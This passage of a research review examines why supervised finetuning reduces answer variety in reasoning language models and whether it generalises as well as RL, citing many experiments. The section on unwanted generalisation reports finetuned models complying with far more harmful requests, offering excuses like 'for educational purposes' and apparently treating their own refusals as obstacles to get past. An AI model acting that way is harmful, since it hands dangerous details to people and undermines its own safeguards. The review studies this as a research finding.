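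Suppose three of four test points are on the correct side of the boundary, each with a score of 1, and the fourth is on the wrong side, with a score of −1. The table shows what happens as the weights grow while the boundary stays in place.

| Size of the weights | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Doubled | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Five times larger | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The classifier becomes surer of all four labels without getting better at telling the two groups apart. This improves its results with one try but worsens them with eight. The same mechanism made pass@1 rise and pass@k fall in Dang and colleagues' linear experiment.

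They say only that something similar is likely in large reasoning models, and the analogy is imperfect. Multiplying all the scores by five has the same effect as dividing the temperature by five, so a user could undo it completely by sampling at five times the temperature. In their language models, pass@8 fell even at the best temperature they tried, so finetuning must have changed more than the scale of the scores. The proof also describes training that never stops, while SFT usually stops after a few epochs.

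The training data must also be separable. If two traces for a problem begin identically and then diverge, no model can give both continuations a probability of 1. A dataset with one trace per problem has few such conflicts, so a large model can come close to giving every token a probability of 1.

### When cross-entropy preserves variety

As the example of ten valid traces showed, cross-entropy does not favour certainty when the training data is varied enough. In the two-answer example, training on an endless supply of new problems would bring q to 0.6, the true frequency, and pass@8 to 0.993. Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1. The two are equivalent on a training set with one answer per problem, but not on average over new problems.

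Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this argument precise. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two responses to the same prompt match, or their average similarity. They prove that the model's collision probability differs from the target distribution's by at most the square root of the KL divergence. This divergence is the model's average loss on the target data minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. If it is 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

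Four small models were finetuned on survey answers and on human solutions to programming problems. Before finetuning, the average similarity among a model's programs was between 0.74 and 1.64 times that among the human programs. SFT moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below, so it made some models more varied and others less.

These results don't transfer easily to long traces. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, at which point the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. But a model can still have good coverage when its divergence is large. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies a task in which a model trained by next-token prediction has a large divergence over whole sequences, yet produces good responses often enough for best-of-N selection to work.

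### Rare patterns and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko, who attribute the lost variety to neglected rare patterns and forgetting, designed a loss to address both. They call it TOFU, for tempered focal loss. To limit forgetting, it uses the gentler updates of GEM. To give rare patterns more influence, it multiplies each update by a weight from focal loss, a method developed for computer vision:

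g = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where p is the probability of the training token. With γ = 2, the weight is 1.22 at p = 0.1, 0.60 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.9.

On short-story prompts, ordinary SFT of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model raised the overlap between responses from 11.4 to 22.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while TOFU raised it to 12.7. A language model judge rated the stories 3.9 out of 5 before finetuning, 4.8 after ordinary SFT and 4.6 after TOFU, so TOFU kept most of the improvement in quality.

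For mathematics, Klypa and Cherednichenko finetuned three models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions and tested each on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model trained with TOFU solved a larger share of problems in repeated tries than the one trained with cross-entropy, by 1.2 to 7.7 points. Its average success rate on a single try was lower in eight of the nine. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, where single-try success fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, while the share solved in repeated tries rose from 81.7% to 88.0%.

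Klypa and Cherednichenko's evidence for their two causes is indirect. They take the benefit of focal loss as evidence that models neglect rare patterns, but they do not count how often rare patterns from the training data appear in the responses. The focal weight also shrinks as the model becomes more certain, much like the pass@N weight, so the benefit fits the overconfidence explanation equally well.

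### Making the model more certain, or protecting the alternatives

If too much certainty lowers pass@k, a loss that increases certainty should lower it further. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) uses such a loss, which gives more weight to tokens that already have a high probability under the model. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares DFT with cross-entropy by finetuning Qwen3-4B on chat data and testing it on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Pass@1 was about the same with DFT (37.8%) as with cross-entropy (38.7%), but pass@16 was 59.6% with DFT and 79.2% with cross-entropy.

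*PriFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DFT left many tokens with almost no entropy, and its pass@k soon levelled off. Pass@k stayed strong up to 64 tries when the loss weights came from the pretrained model instead, which kept growing confidence from reinforcing itself.

The LP-SFT loss itself fits the overconfidence explanation less well. It lets the training token's probability rise as far as cross-entropy would take it, and penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens that were likely under the base model. In the four-token example from the background section, the alternatives to the training token start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The single cross-entropy update reduces the ratio between the most and least likely of them from 4 to about 3. LP-SFT penalises that change but allows all three to become rare.

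In the same Qwen3-4B experiment, LP-SFT scored 50.2% at pass@1 and 83.4% at pass@16, ahead of cross-entropy on both. Wang, Bi and colleagues also measured what share of the alternatives with a probability of at least 5% in the base model fell below 0.1% after finetuning. The share was 3.7% to 13.3% with cross-entropy, about 70% with DFT and 0.8% to 1.8% with LP-SFT. However, cross-entropy remained ahead of LP-SFT on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B.

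*Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the constraint further, with a loss that lets the gaps between alternatives widen and penalises only shrinking. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this loss raised pass@4 on MATH-500 to 80.5%, compared with 77.5% for LP-SFT, 54.9% for cross-entropy and 47.7% for GEM. Keeping good alternatives ahead of bad ones seems to matter more than softening the distribution in general, which was evidently not enough.

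These comparisons only partly measure narrowing. The models were finetuned on general chat data, and ordinary SFT lowered pass@1 on MATH-500 from 48.1% to 28.0%, so much of the difference in results between loss functions comes from how much mathematical ability each model lost.

Wang, Gu and colleagues ran a test closer to the usual case, with 46,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Their method, CurioSFT, adds a higher-temperature version of the model's own predictions as a second target in SFT. It raises the temperature most where the model is already unsure, for example before a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", and least on names and numbers. Average accuracy on mathematics was 51.0% after CurioSFT, compared with 48.5% after ordinary SFT. After later RL, it was 58.7% for models that started from CurioSFT and 53.7% for those that started from ordinary SFT.

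More entropy did not always help. The bonus for entropy at every token, described in the background section, did not raise pass@32. GEM ended with more entropy than CurioSFT (0.66 against 0.43) but had lower accuracy both before and after RL. Ordinary SFT had raised average entropy, so low average entropy can't be limiting these models.

### A rival explanation or a mechanism

Overconfidence is better seen as a possible mechanism for the other explanations than as a rival to them, because it describes how strongly a model favours one response but not which response it favours. A model could become too sure of the method its base model preferred, as sharpening predicts, or of the method in its training traces, as memorisation predicts.

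Overconfidence is linked especially closely to memorisation because, with one trace per problem, fitting the training text is the same process as becoming certain of it. But a model can also become overconfident without copying its training traces, because the certainty it learns on training problems can carry over to new ones.

Sharpening can happen without overconfidence. Selecting the likelier samples makes the training data less varied, so a model that matched the data perfectly would give less varied answers without being more certain than the data justifies. The same is true of a student model that copies a teacher with few methods.

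The overconfidence explanation makes one distinct prediction, that changing only the loss should change how much variety a model keeps. The experiments with DFT, TOFU and the pass@N loss all support this prediction. But the loss alone does not explain why a model would become certain at a choice point where different training traces continue in different ways.

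## The explanation from ambiguous choices in the data

A solution shows which steps its author took, but often not why. *Reasoning modes*, a web article about the research of Nguyen and colleagues, gives the example of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies the known primes together and adds one. This step looks arbitrary until later lines show its purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that steps like this cause the loss of variety. At a choice point, SFT trains the model to predict the step in the trace, even though the preceding text gives no reason to choose it. The model can lower its loss by linking the step to irrelevant features of the problem, such as the order of the facts. When a new problem has similar features, the model predicts one continuation with high confidence, and the others disappear from its samples. A choice point can be as small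 as a step in algebra or as large as the decision to write a program instead of prose.

### A graph with one choice point

The main experiment uses chains of simple definitions. A small example, modelled on one in *Reasoning modes*, asks for the value of z:

u = 5, v = u + 3, w = v + 4, y = u + 6, z = y + 2

Two chains start at u. One runs through v to w, and the other through y to z. A forward solution starts with u, then computes y = 11 and z = 13. Its choice point comes right after u, where the next line could compute either v or y. Only y leads to z, but the solution doesn't include the reasoning that would show this.

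A backward solution starts with z = y + 2. Replacing y gives z = u + 8, and replacing u gives 13. Each variable has only one definition, so there is never a choice of what to substitute.

In the experiment, each graph had two branches of length ten. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B for 16 epochs on 6,400 problems with either forward or backward solutions. With backward solutions, pass@k quickly came close to 1 for every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell, with the biggest drop at the largest k.

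This pattern would appear if the model committed early to one branch. As in the earlier example with two possible answers per problem, a model that always makes the same choice can do better on its first try but gains nothing from further tries.

Nguyen and colleagues checked for such commitment by measuring the probability the model gave to the first variable it chose to compute. This probability rose sharply during training, and by the last epoch it was high for wrong branches as well as right ones. They also reordered the definitions in the prompt, which doesn't change the problem. The model sometimes switched branches, so its choice depended partly on the order of the definitions.

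A control experiment kept the forward order but began each solution with a line that listed the variables the target depends on and named the branch to take. Pass@32 then stayed at 0.99 or above for Qwen throughout training, and rose from 0.94 to 1.00 for EvoLM. The forward order was therefore not the problem. However, besides giving a reason for the choice, the added line supplied the search that ordinary forward solutions leave out, because it listed the variables from the target back to the start.

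When Nguyen and colleagues applied RL with GRPO after one epoch of SFT, pass@k again fell for the forward model but not for the backward one. This is weaker evidence, because RL can remove variety even without ambiguous traces. Dang and colleagues prove that if several options are equally good, GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting model ends up choosing the same one every time. The backward model may also have had little left to learn, since GRPO makes no update when every sample is correct.

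A more basic limitation of the graph task as a test of variety is that each problem has only one correct path. A model that wrote the same backward solution every time would still score 1 at every k. The experiment shows that narrowing can lead to wrong answers when there are choice points, but not that models trained without choice points keep more variety.

### Why the right branch is hard to learn

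The first step in the graph task isn't strictly ambiguous, because anyone can find the right branch by working back from the target. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced this kind of graph and explained why models fail to learn this backward search.

During training, the model predicts each step given the correct earlier steps. After the first step, it only has to look up which point comes next, and it learns this quickly. Only the first step requires planning, and the only feedback on that plan is the loss on a single token. If the plan needs several operations in sequence and any mistake makes the answer wrong, that loss barely indicates which operation to correct.

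Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs with d branches, the models chose the right branch about 1/d of the time, which is no better than guessing. Training on reversed paths greatly improved accuracy. Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that standard language models can solve the original task if the training signal changes, so the choice is hard but possible to learn.

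The models fitted the training graphs perfectly but guessed on new ones, which suggests that they memorised the first step of each training path. Bachmann and Nagarajan name memorisation as the alternative to solving the task. The graph experiments therefore also support the memorisation explanation, and they help explain why a model would memorise at one particular step.

### Half prose and half code

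Nguyen and colleagues' second experiment is closer to ordinary SFT, and here both options are valid. They collected solutions to GSM8K training problems from two public datasets, one with prose solutions and one with Python programs, and built two training sets, each half prose and half code. In the first set, each problem had a solution in only one style, while in the second, every problem had solutions in both.

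With one style per problem, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. Pass@k at large k dropped only slightly when every problem had both styles. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model later showed the same pattern.

The two training sets contain the same overall mixture of styles, but their cross-entropy losses differ. The table gives the average loss, in nats, for the choice of style alone. The values for the first training set are for a model that favours the style each problem actually has.

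| Probability of the favoured style | One style per problem | Both styles for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

If each problem is shown with only one style of solution, the model can bring this loss close to zero by learning which problems are solved with code. Unless the style happens to match something meaningful in the problems, the model must rely on details such as names and numbers. If each problem is shown with both styles, any preference for one style raises the loss, because half the solutions to that problem use the other.

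A preference learned from such details can carry over to new problems that share them. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of responses to each test problem that used code. These shares clustered near 0 and 1 after training on one style per problem, but were more balanced after training on both styles for each problem.

Committing to one style lowers pass@k when only one of the two works. Suppose solutions in prose are correct half the time and solutions in code never are. A model that uses the two styles equally often on each problem has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90. A model that always uses prose on half of such problems and always uses code on the rest has the same average pass@1, but its average pass@8 is 0.50.

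This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because only the arrangement of the styles differs between the two training sets. It doesn't show which features the models used to choose a style. A direct test would use code solutions only for training problems with some harmless feature, such as a name beginning with A, and then add or remove that feature in the test problems.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined released models that DeepSeek had finetuned on a mixture of direct solutions and long ones with backtracking. Changing the first word of the reasoning to "Okay" or "To" could change the response length by a factor of up to 5.8 and accuracy by up to 20%. Sampling from several likely first words also recovered some lost pass@k in other finetuned models. But if the long solutions in the training data often begin with "Okay", the word is a useful sign that a long solution will follow.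 The experiment therefore shows that these models settle on a style early, but it is weaker evidence that they choose the style for irrelevant reasons.

### Several solutions to the same problem

If the explanation is right, training on a fixed number of examples should preserve more coverage when they include different solutions to the same problem. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 training examples in *Reasoning Path Divergence*. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, pass@16 was 77.4% after training on one solution to each of 300 problems, and 77.2% after training on three random solutions to each of 100 problems. It rose to 79.3% when they selected problems and solutions for their differences.

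More solutions therefore didn't help unless they were really different. Ju and colleagues used a language model to compare the solutions to 1,600 problems, each with at least ten solutions. For 58% of the problems, the model classified all the solutions as following essentially the same strategy. The choice of problems mattered more than the choice of solutions. When the problems were chosen at random, selecting varied solutions raised pass@16 by only 0.2 points.

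*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared two training sets, each with 7,408 self-generated solutions to GSM8K problems. One set had 16 approaches to each of 463 problems, and the other had one solution to each of 7,408 problems. After RL, the model trained on 16 approaches per problem did better for every k, with an average relative improvement of about 7%.

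Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, ran larger comparisons. From the same pool of correct solutions, they selected two sets of equal size, one with varied sequences of steps and one with similar sequences. After RL, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on the varied set scored 16.9 points higher at pass@8 than one trained on the similar set, on types of puzzle absent from the SFT data. Varied traces also improved mathematics scores by 3.4 to 6.2 points when a single model had written the whole pool, so the benefit doesn't require several teachers.

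Most of these measurements came after RL, so they don't show directly how much variety SFT left. In a smaller check before RL, using only 64 prompts, the model trained on varied traces gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 35 prompts (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the other model. The selection also spread the traces across the whole dataset rather than specifically pairing different solutions to the same problem.

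All three studies support the general claim that varied training data helps. But none of them tests whether the models had learned irrelevant cues, so their results, like those of *Don't Repeat Yourself*, also fit other explanations.

### Optimal moves in board games

Variety can be measured more exactly in board games, because a solver can list every good move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants with larger boards or different winning shapes. They wanted to know how much of the lost variety was a necessary result of better play.

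Suppose a position has n legal moves, m of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy, in bits, can be at most

H = h(p) + p log₂ m + (1 − p) log₂(n − m)

where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. A model reaches this maximum by spreading p evenly over the optimal moves and the remaining probability evenly over the others.

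In a position with six legal moves, three of them optimal, random play has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A model that plays the three optimal moves equally often plays perfectly and has an entropy of 1.58 bits. A model that always plays the same optimal move has an entropy of zero. Perfect play therefore requires losing only 1 bit, and losing the other 1.58 bits is unnecessary.

Sha and colleagues sampled eight moves for each of 200 positions per game, at several points during training. When the training data gave one optimal move per position, entropy usually fell sharply in the first few epochs, well before accuracy became high. Some models became almost deterministic while still making many mistakes. Estimates from eight samples tend to understate entropy, which explains part of the gap between the measured entropy and its maximum, but not why a model plays almost the same move every time.

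They also trained on all the optimal moves for each position, using the same positions and the same number of examples. These models stayed closer to the maximum. When a written evaluation of the legal moves came before each answer, these models were about as accurate on training positions as models trained on one move per position, and their answers were clearly more varied. Without it, they were often less accurate.

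Raising the temperature did little to undo the narrowing that followed training on one move per position. An increase from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the diversity of games, on Sha and colleagues' entropy measure, by 0.73 for the base model but by only 0.09 for the model after SFT.

This supports the claim that showing one of several good options removes more variety than accuracy requires. It is less clear that irrelevant cues cause the loss. When several moves were optimal, the training data always used the first one on the solver's list. If that list has a consistent order, the model could have learned a real rule, and its narrow play would accurately imitate the data. A position with four optimal moves also appeared four times in the data, with the same answer each time in one version and a different answer each time in the other. The two versions therefore differ in how often each answer repeats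 as well as in how many answers the model sees.

The games were small and deterministic, and all the finetuned models came from one base model. Sha and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### The opening step under RL

If choice points cause the loss of variety, the loss should occur mainly where solutions branch. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found this pattern under RL in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution and group them by their opening, which is the first number and operation.

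In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 320 samples per problem covered 33.7% of the valid solutions early in training and 11.1% at the end. Zhou and Li compared how probable the same solutions were at the two stages. The average drop in log-probability was 16 times as large for tokens before the first operation as for tokens after it. In a second run, with a different RL algorithm, the ratio was 11.

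The trained model could still carry out the later steps of solutions whose openings it seldom used. It produced a valid solution with a given one of these openings only 1.8% of the time on its own, but 21.2% of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the opening.

These results support Nguyen and colleagues' account of where narrowing happens but not their account of why, because RL has no supplied traces with missing reasons. Zhou and Li attribute the loss of variety to a feedback loop in which openings that are already common in the model's samples receive more updates and become even more common. This is the selection bias from the sharpening explanation, applied to the first step.

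### Comparison with sharpening and memorisation

The three explanations make different predictions about finetuning data that contains choice points.

| | Sharpening | Memorisation | Ambiguous choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation that dominates | The one the base model favoured | The one in the training traces | One that depends on incidental features of the problem |
| Effect of adding the reason for a choice | Little change | Little change | Less loss of pass@k |
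| Effect of giving both styles for every problem | Narrowing towards the base model's favourite | More balanced use of styles | More balanced use of styles |

The prose-and-code experiment is the hardest result for sharpening to explain. Both training sets started from the same base models, so the base models' preferences can't explain why training on one set led models to commit to one style while training on the other led them to balance the two. Nguyen and colleagues' results don't rule out that those preferences influence which style a model uses for a particular problem.

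This explanation is harder to separate from memorisation, because learning which training problems have code is itself a way of fitting the training texts. Nguyen and colleagues add evidence that a model trained on an even mixture of styles can still commit to one style on new problems. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards certainty, and the arrangement of the data determines whether certainty lowers the loss.

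It is unclear how much of the narrowing in ordinary reasoning models comes from ambiguous choices in the data. The graph task has one obvious choice point near the start, and a wrong branch can't reach the answer. Long traces from a teacher model may contain many choices, some of them unimportant, and often include failed attempts and corrections. A model trained on such traces can recover from a bad first choice, so losing variety at that point may reduce pass@k less. That would fit the milder effect in Dang and colleagues' run on DeepSeek-R1's traces, although that run differed from their main experiment in several other ways.

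## Does supervised finetuning really fail to generalise?

The memorisation explanation is appealing largely because Chu and colleagues found that more SFT lowered accuracy under changed rules, while more RL raised it. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with different prompts, traces, training lengths and amounts of data. In many of these experiments SFT generalised well, and in some it did as well as RL.

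### A single fixed prompt

In Chu and colleagues' training data for the card game, a king always counted as 10. A model that ignored the card values in the prompt and always used 10 would have the same training loss as one that read them, so nothing in the data favours reading the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this accounts for much of the failure to generalise.

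They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The Sokoban training set had 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with a good move, labelled "up", "down", "left" or "right". In the tests, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

With one fixed prompt, accuracy under the new names rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Lin and colleagues then ran a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, close to their scores of 98% and 92% on ordinary puzzles. The models could still solve Sokoban, but they kept answering in the training vocabulary. This is the same error as the answer "northwest" in Chu and colleagues' navigation task.

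Llama behaved the same way in the card game, scoring 68% on the trick test and 71% on ordinary hands. But Qwen scored only 1% on the trick test and 61% on ordinary hands, so its mistakes can't come from still using the old card values.

Lin and colleagues wanted the models to use the rule in the prompt, so they named the moves with four random words in each Sokoban example and used several sets of card values in the card game. They also tried training on reasoning traces instead of answers alone. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

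| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, moves named by random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid, two boxes | Cards, training values | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one prompt | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| Traces, one prompt | 100% | 22% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
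| Traces, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem of renamed moves, and they helped when face cards were worth 5. They barely helped with the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Numbers above 10 never appeared in the training hands, and a model that answers without writing out its reasoning seems unable to do arithmetic with them. Training on reasoning traces raised accuracy on that test to 86%, even with a single prompt. The fixed prompt is only part of why models failed at the card game, and the lack of written reasoning seems to matter more.

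The comparison with RL favours SFT. The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RL on the same tasks, and Lin and colleagues kept only the correct ones. RL also did poorly in some cases. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, which suggests a poor training run. For every method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, which favours methods whose accuracy peaks early and then collapses.

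### A dip followed by a recovery

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model finetuned only on mathematics improves in other subjects. Training ran for eight epochs on 20,480 problems, each with one correct trace from Qwen3-32B. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base. Figures outside the base column are averages over three runs. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

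| Test | Base | After a quarter of an epoch | After 1 epoch | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one epoch, the model had improved slightly in programming and science but had become worse at following instructions. After eight epochs, it was better than the base model on every test in the table. With a lower learning rate, the one-epoch results were worse, and the scores for programming, MMLU-Pro and IFEval were all below the base model's. Some earlier reports that SFT fails to generalise may therefore describe models that had not trained for long enough.

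Unfinished answers probably cause much of the dip. At the low point, responses to MMLU-Pro questions averaged 27,300 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so many of them must have reached the limit before giving an answer. The base model had averaged about 900 tokens, and by the end of training the average was 4,100. The model seems to have learned to write long responses before it learned to use the extra length well.

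The pattern also appeared with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with programming traces instead of mathematical ones. Recovery was less complete in some other models. Granite-4.1-8B-Base improved from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. When Ren and colleagues trained more aggressively, with double the learning rate held constant for 16 epochs, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

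The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this recovery with Jin and colleagues' finding that out-of-distribution accuracy first rose and then declined. Yu and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the difference. The Sokoban results fit that suggestion, since accuracy under renamed moves also rose and then fell. More training can help when the test only changes the subject, but it strengthens the wrong habit when the test changes a rule that never varied in training.

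### Which traces and which models

Training on poor solutions can make SFT look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on human solutions to the same problems from the public collection NuminaMath. These were usually short and sometimes left out steps. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench, from 64.2% to 52.8% on IFEval, and even from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH-500. Shortness alone doesn't explain these drops, because all three scores rose above the base model's when the training data was only the final write-ups from Qwen3-32B's responses, without the reasoning.

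The most surprising training set contained only traces for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. After training on it, the model scored 91.5% on MATH-500, up from 77.8%, and 41.7% on AIME 2024, up from 14.7%. Its programming score rose by about 6 points. Copying Countdown solutions would not help on these tests, so this is strong evidence that the gains did not come from copying.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned procedures such as backtracking and checking, which are useful in many subjects. The result also fits the sharpening explanation, because arithmetic puzzles can't have taught the model geometry, so the traces must have helped it use knowledge it already had. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which is larger but started out weaker at mathematics, gained less than one point on MATH-500 from the same traces.

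The strength of the base model mattered with mathematics traces too. The small Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, but fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Guessing would give about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, and the model's responses there averaged 28,200 tokens, so most of the failures were probably unfinished answers. In one number problem, the model copied the style of careful checking but could not finish a check. It found the right candidates, then repeated that it should check 17, 53 and 71 until it ran out of tokens.

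Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates as for SFT. SFT scored higher on all five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, including 63.3% against 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. As in Yeo and colleagues' comparison, SFT had help from a stronger teacher, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. The result shows that SFT can beat RL on unfamiliar subjects, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

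### An unwanted kind of generalisation

Training on mathematics also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on 300 such requests, with GPT-4.1 judging the responses. The 14-billion-parameter base model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests. This rose to 23.3% after SFT on the write-ups alone and to 53.7% after SFT on the full traces. Both training sets contained the same problems and write-ups, so the reasoning accounts for most of the increase.

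The finetuned model often began with a warning, then gave an excuse such as "for educational purposes" and provided the harmful details. A keyword search found such excuses in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training on write-ups and 67.3% after training on full traces. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a model to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and that the model then treats its own refusal as an obstacle. The keyword search is crude, so the mechanism is uncertain. But compliance clearly rose, which shows that habits learned from mathematics traces can spread to unrelated requests.

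### Matching the amount of data

SFT and RL often train on the same problems but on very different numbers of solutions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to correct for this. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight solutions to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared this run with SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B and from the RL-trained model. The table gives the average score on 12 tests outside mathematics.

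| Training | Number of examples | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

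The small sets have one correct solution per problem. The large sets have as many solutions as the RL run used, and about 71% of these end in a wrong answer. Adding the wrong solutions still improved the results, perhaps because many of their steps are correct. SFT on the roughly 39,600 correct solutions alone came close to RL. Training on them for three epochs took about as much computation as training on the full set but did not match its results, so the benefit came from having more solutions, not just from more updates.

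The best mixture scored 44.4 and RL scored 43.8, a difference about the size of the sampling error, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results support the claim that SFT can match RL, but the scores are too close to show that SFT does better.

Answer format probably explains much of the gap in the small experiments. On MMLU-Pro, the RL model scored 45.7% and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, which is so far below what guessing would give that it suggests the scoring program could not find most of the answers. Ren and colleagues, using a different prompt, measured 34.8% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model on part of the same test, where Hou and colleagues measured 9.2%.

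MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70% of the difference between RL and small-scale SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Without those two tests, the base model averages 37.5, the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 41.7, the one trained on the RL model's solutions 43.2, and the RL model 44.7. RL still scores highest, but SFT clearly generalises even with one solution per problem.

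However, SFT caught up with RL only when its data included solutions from the RL-trained model. Using nearly nine times as many examples from Qwen3-14B alone raised the average by less than two points. SFT could pass on RL's gains, but in this experiment someone had to run RL first. The traces in the Sokoban and card experiments also depended on earlier RL training.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues argue that more data helps because it includes more of the rare solution methods. They used the language model Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each training solution, and found 138 in all, including symmetry arguments and generating functions. By their count, one solution per problem from the RL model covered 101 methods, while eight per problem covered 132. Models trained on the larger sets also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro.

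As a check, they trained a model only on solutions that used common methods. This model used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 550 for a model trained on unfiltered solutions. Among correct responses, the counts were 40 and 108. This is good evidence that models pick up rare methods from their training data. It is weaker evidence that these methods cause the better scores, because a model that answers more questions correctly for any other reason will also have more correct responses that use rare methods.

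They also prove a theorem about a very simple model, which has one attention layer and takes one training step. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer goes with a different cue in the prompt. In the SFT data, one answer is common and the others are rare. An out-of-distribution prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching answer is correct. If that answer makes up a share p of the SFT data for its question, then for large K:

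- After RL, the error rate is at most of order 1/K³, whatever the value of p.
- After SFT, the error rate is also at most of order 1/K³ if p is at least 1/log K.
- After SFT, accuracy is at most one half if p is 1/K or less.

With K = 100, the two thresholds for p are about 0.22 and 0.01. Because the shares add up to 1, at most four answers can reach 0.22, so the theorem guarantees success for SFT on only a few methods per question. The guarantee also depends on a method's share of the solutions, and drawing eight solutions instead of one from the same source gives about eight times as many examples of a rare method without changing its expected share. The theorem therefore explains why a source that uses its methods more evenly helps, but it doesn't directly explain why more solutions from one source help.

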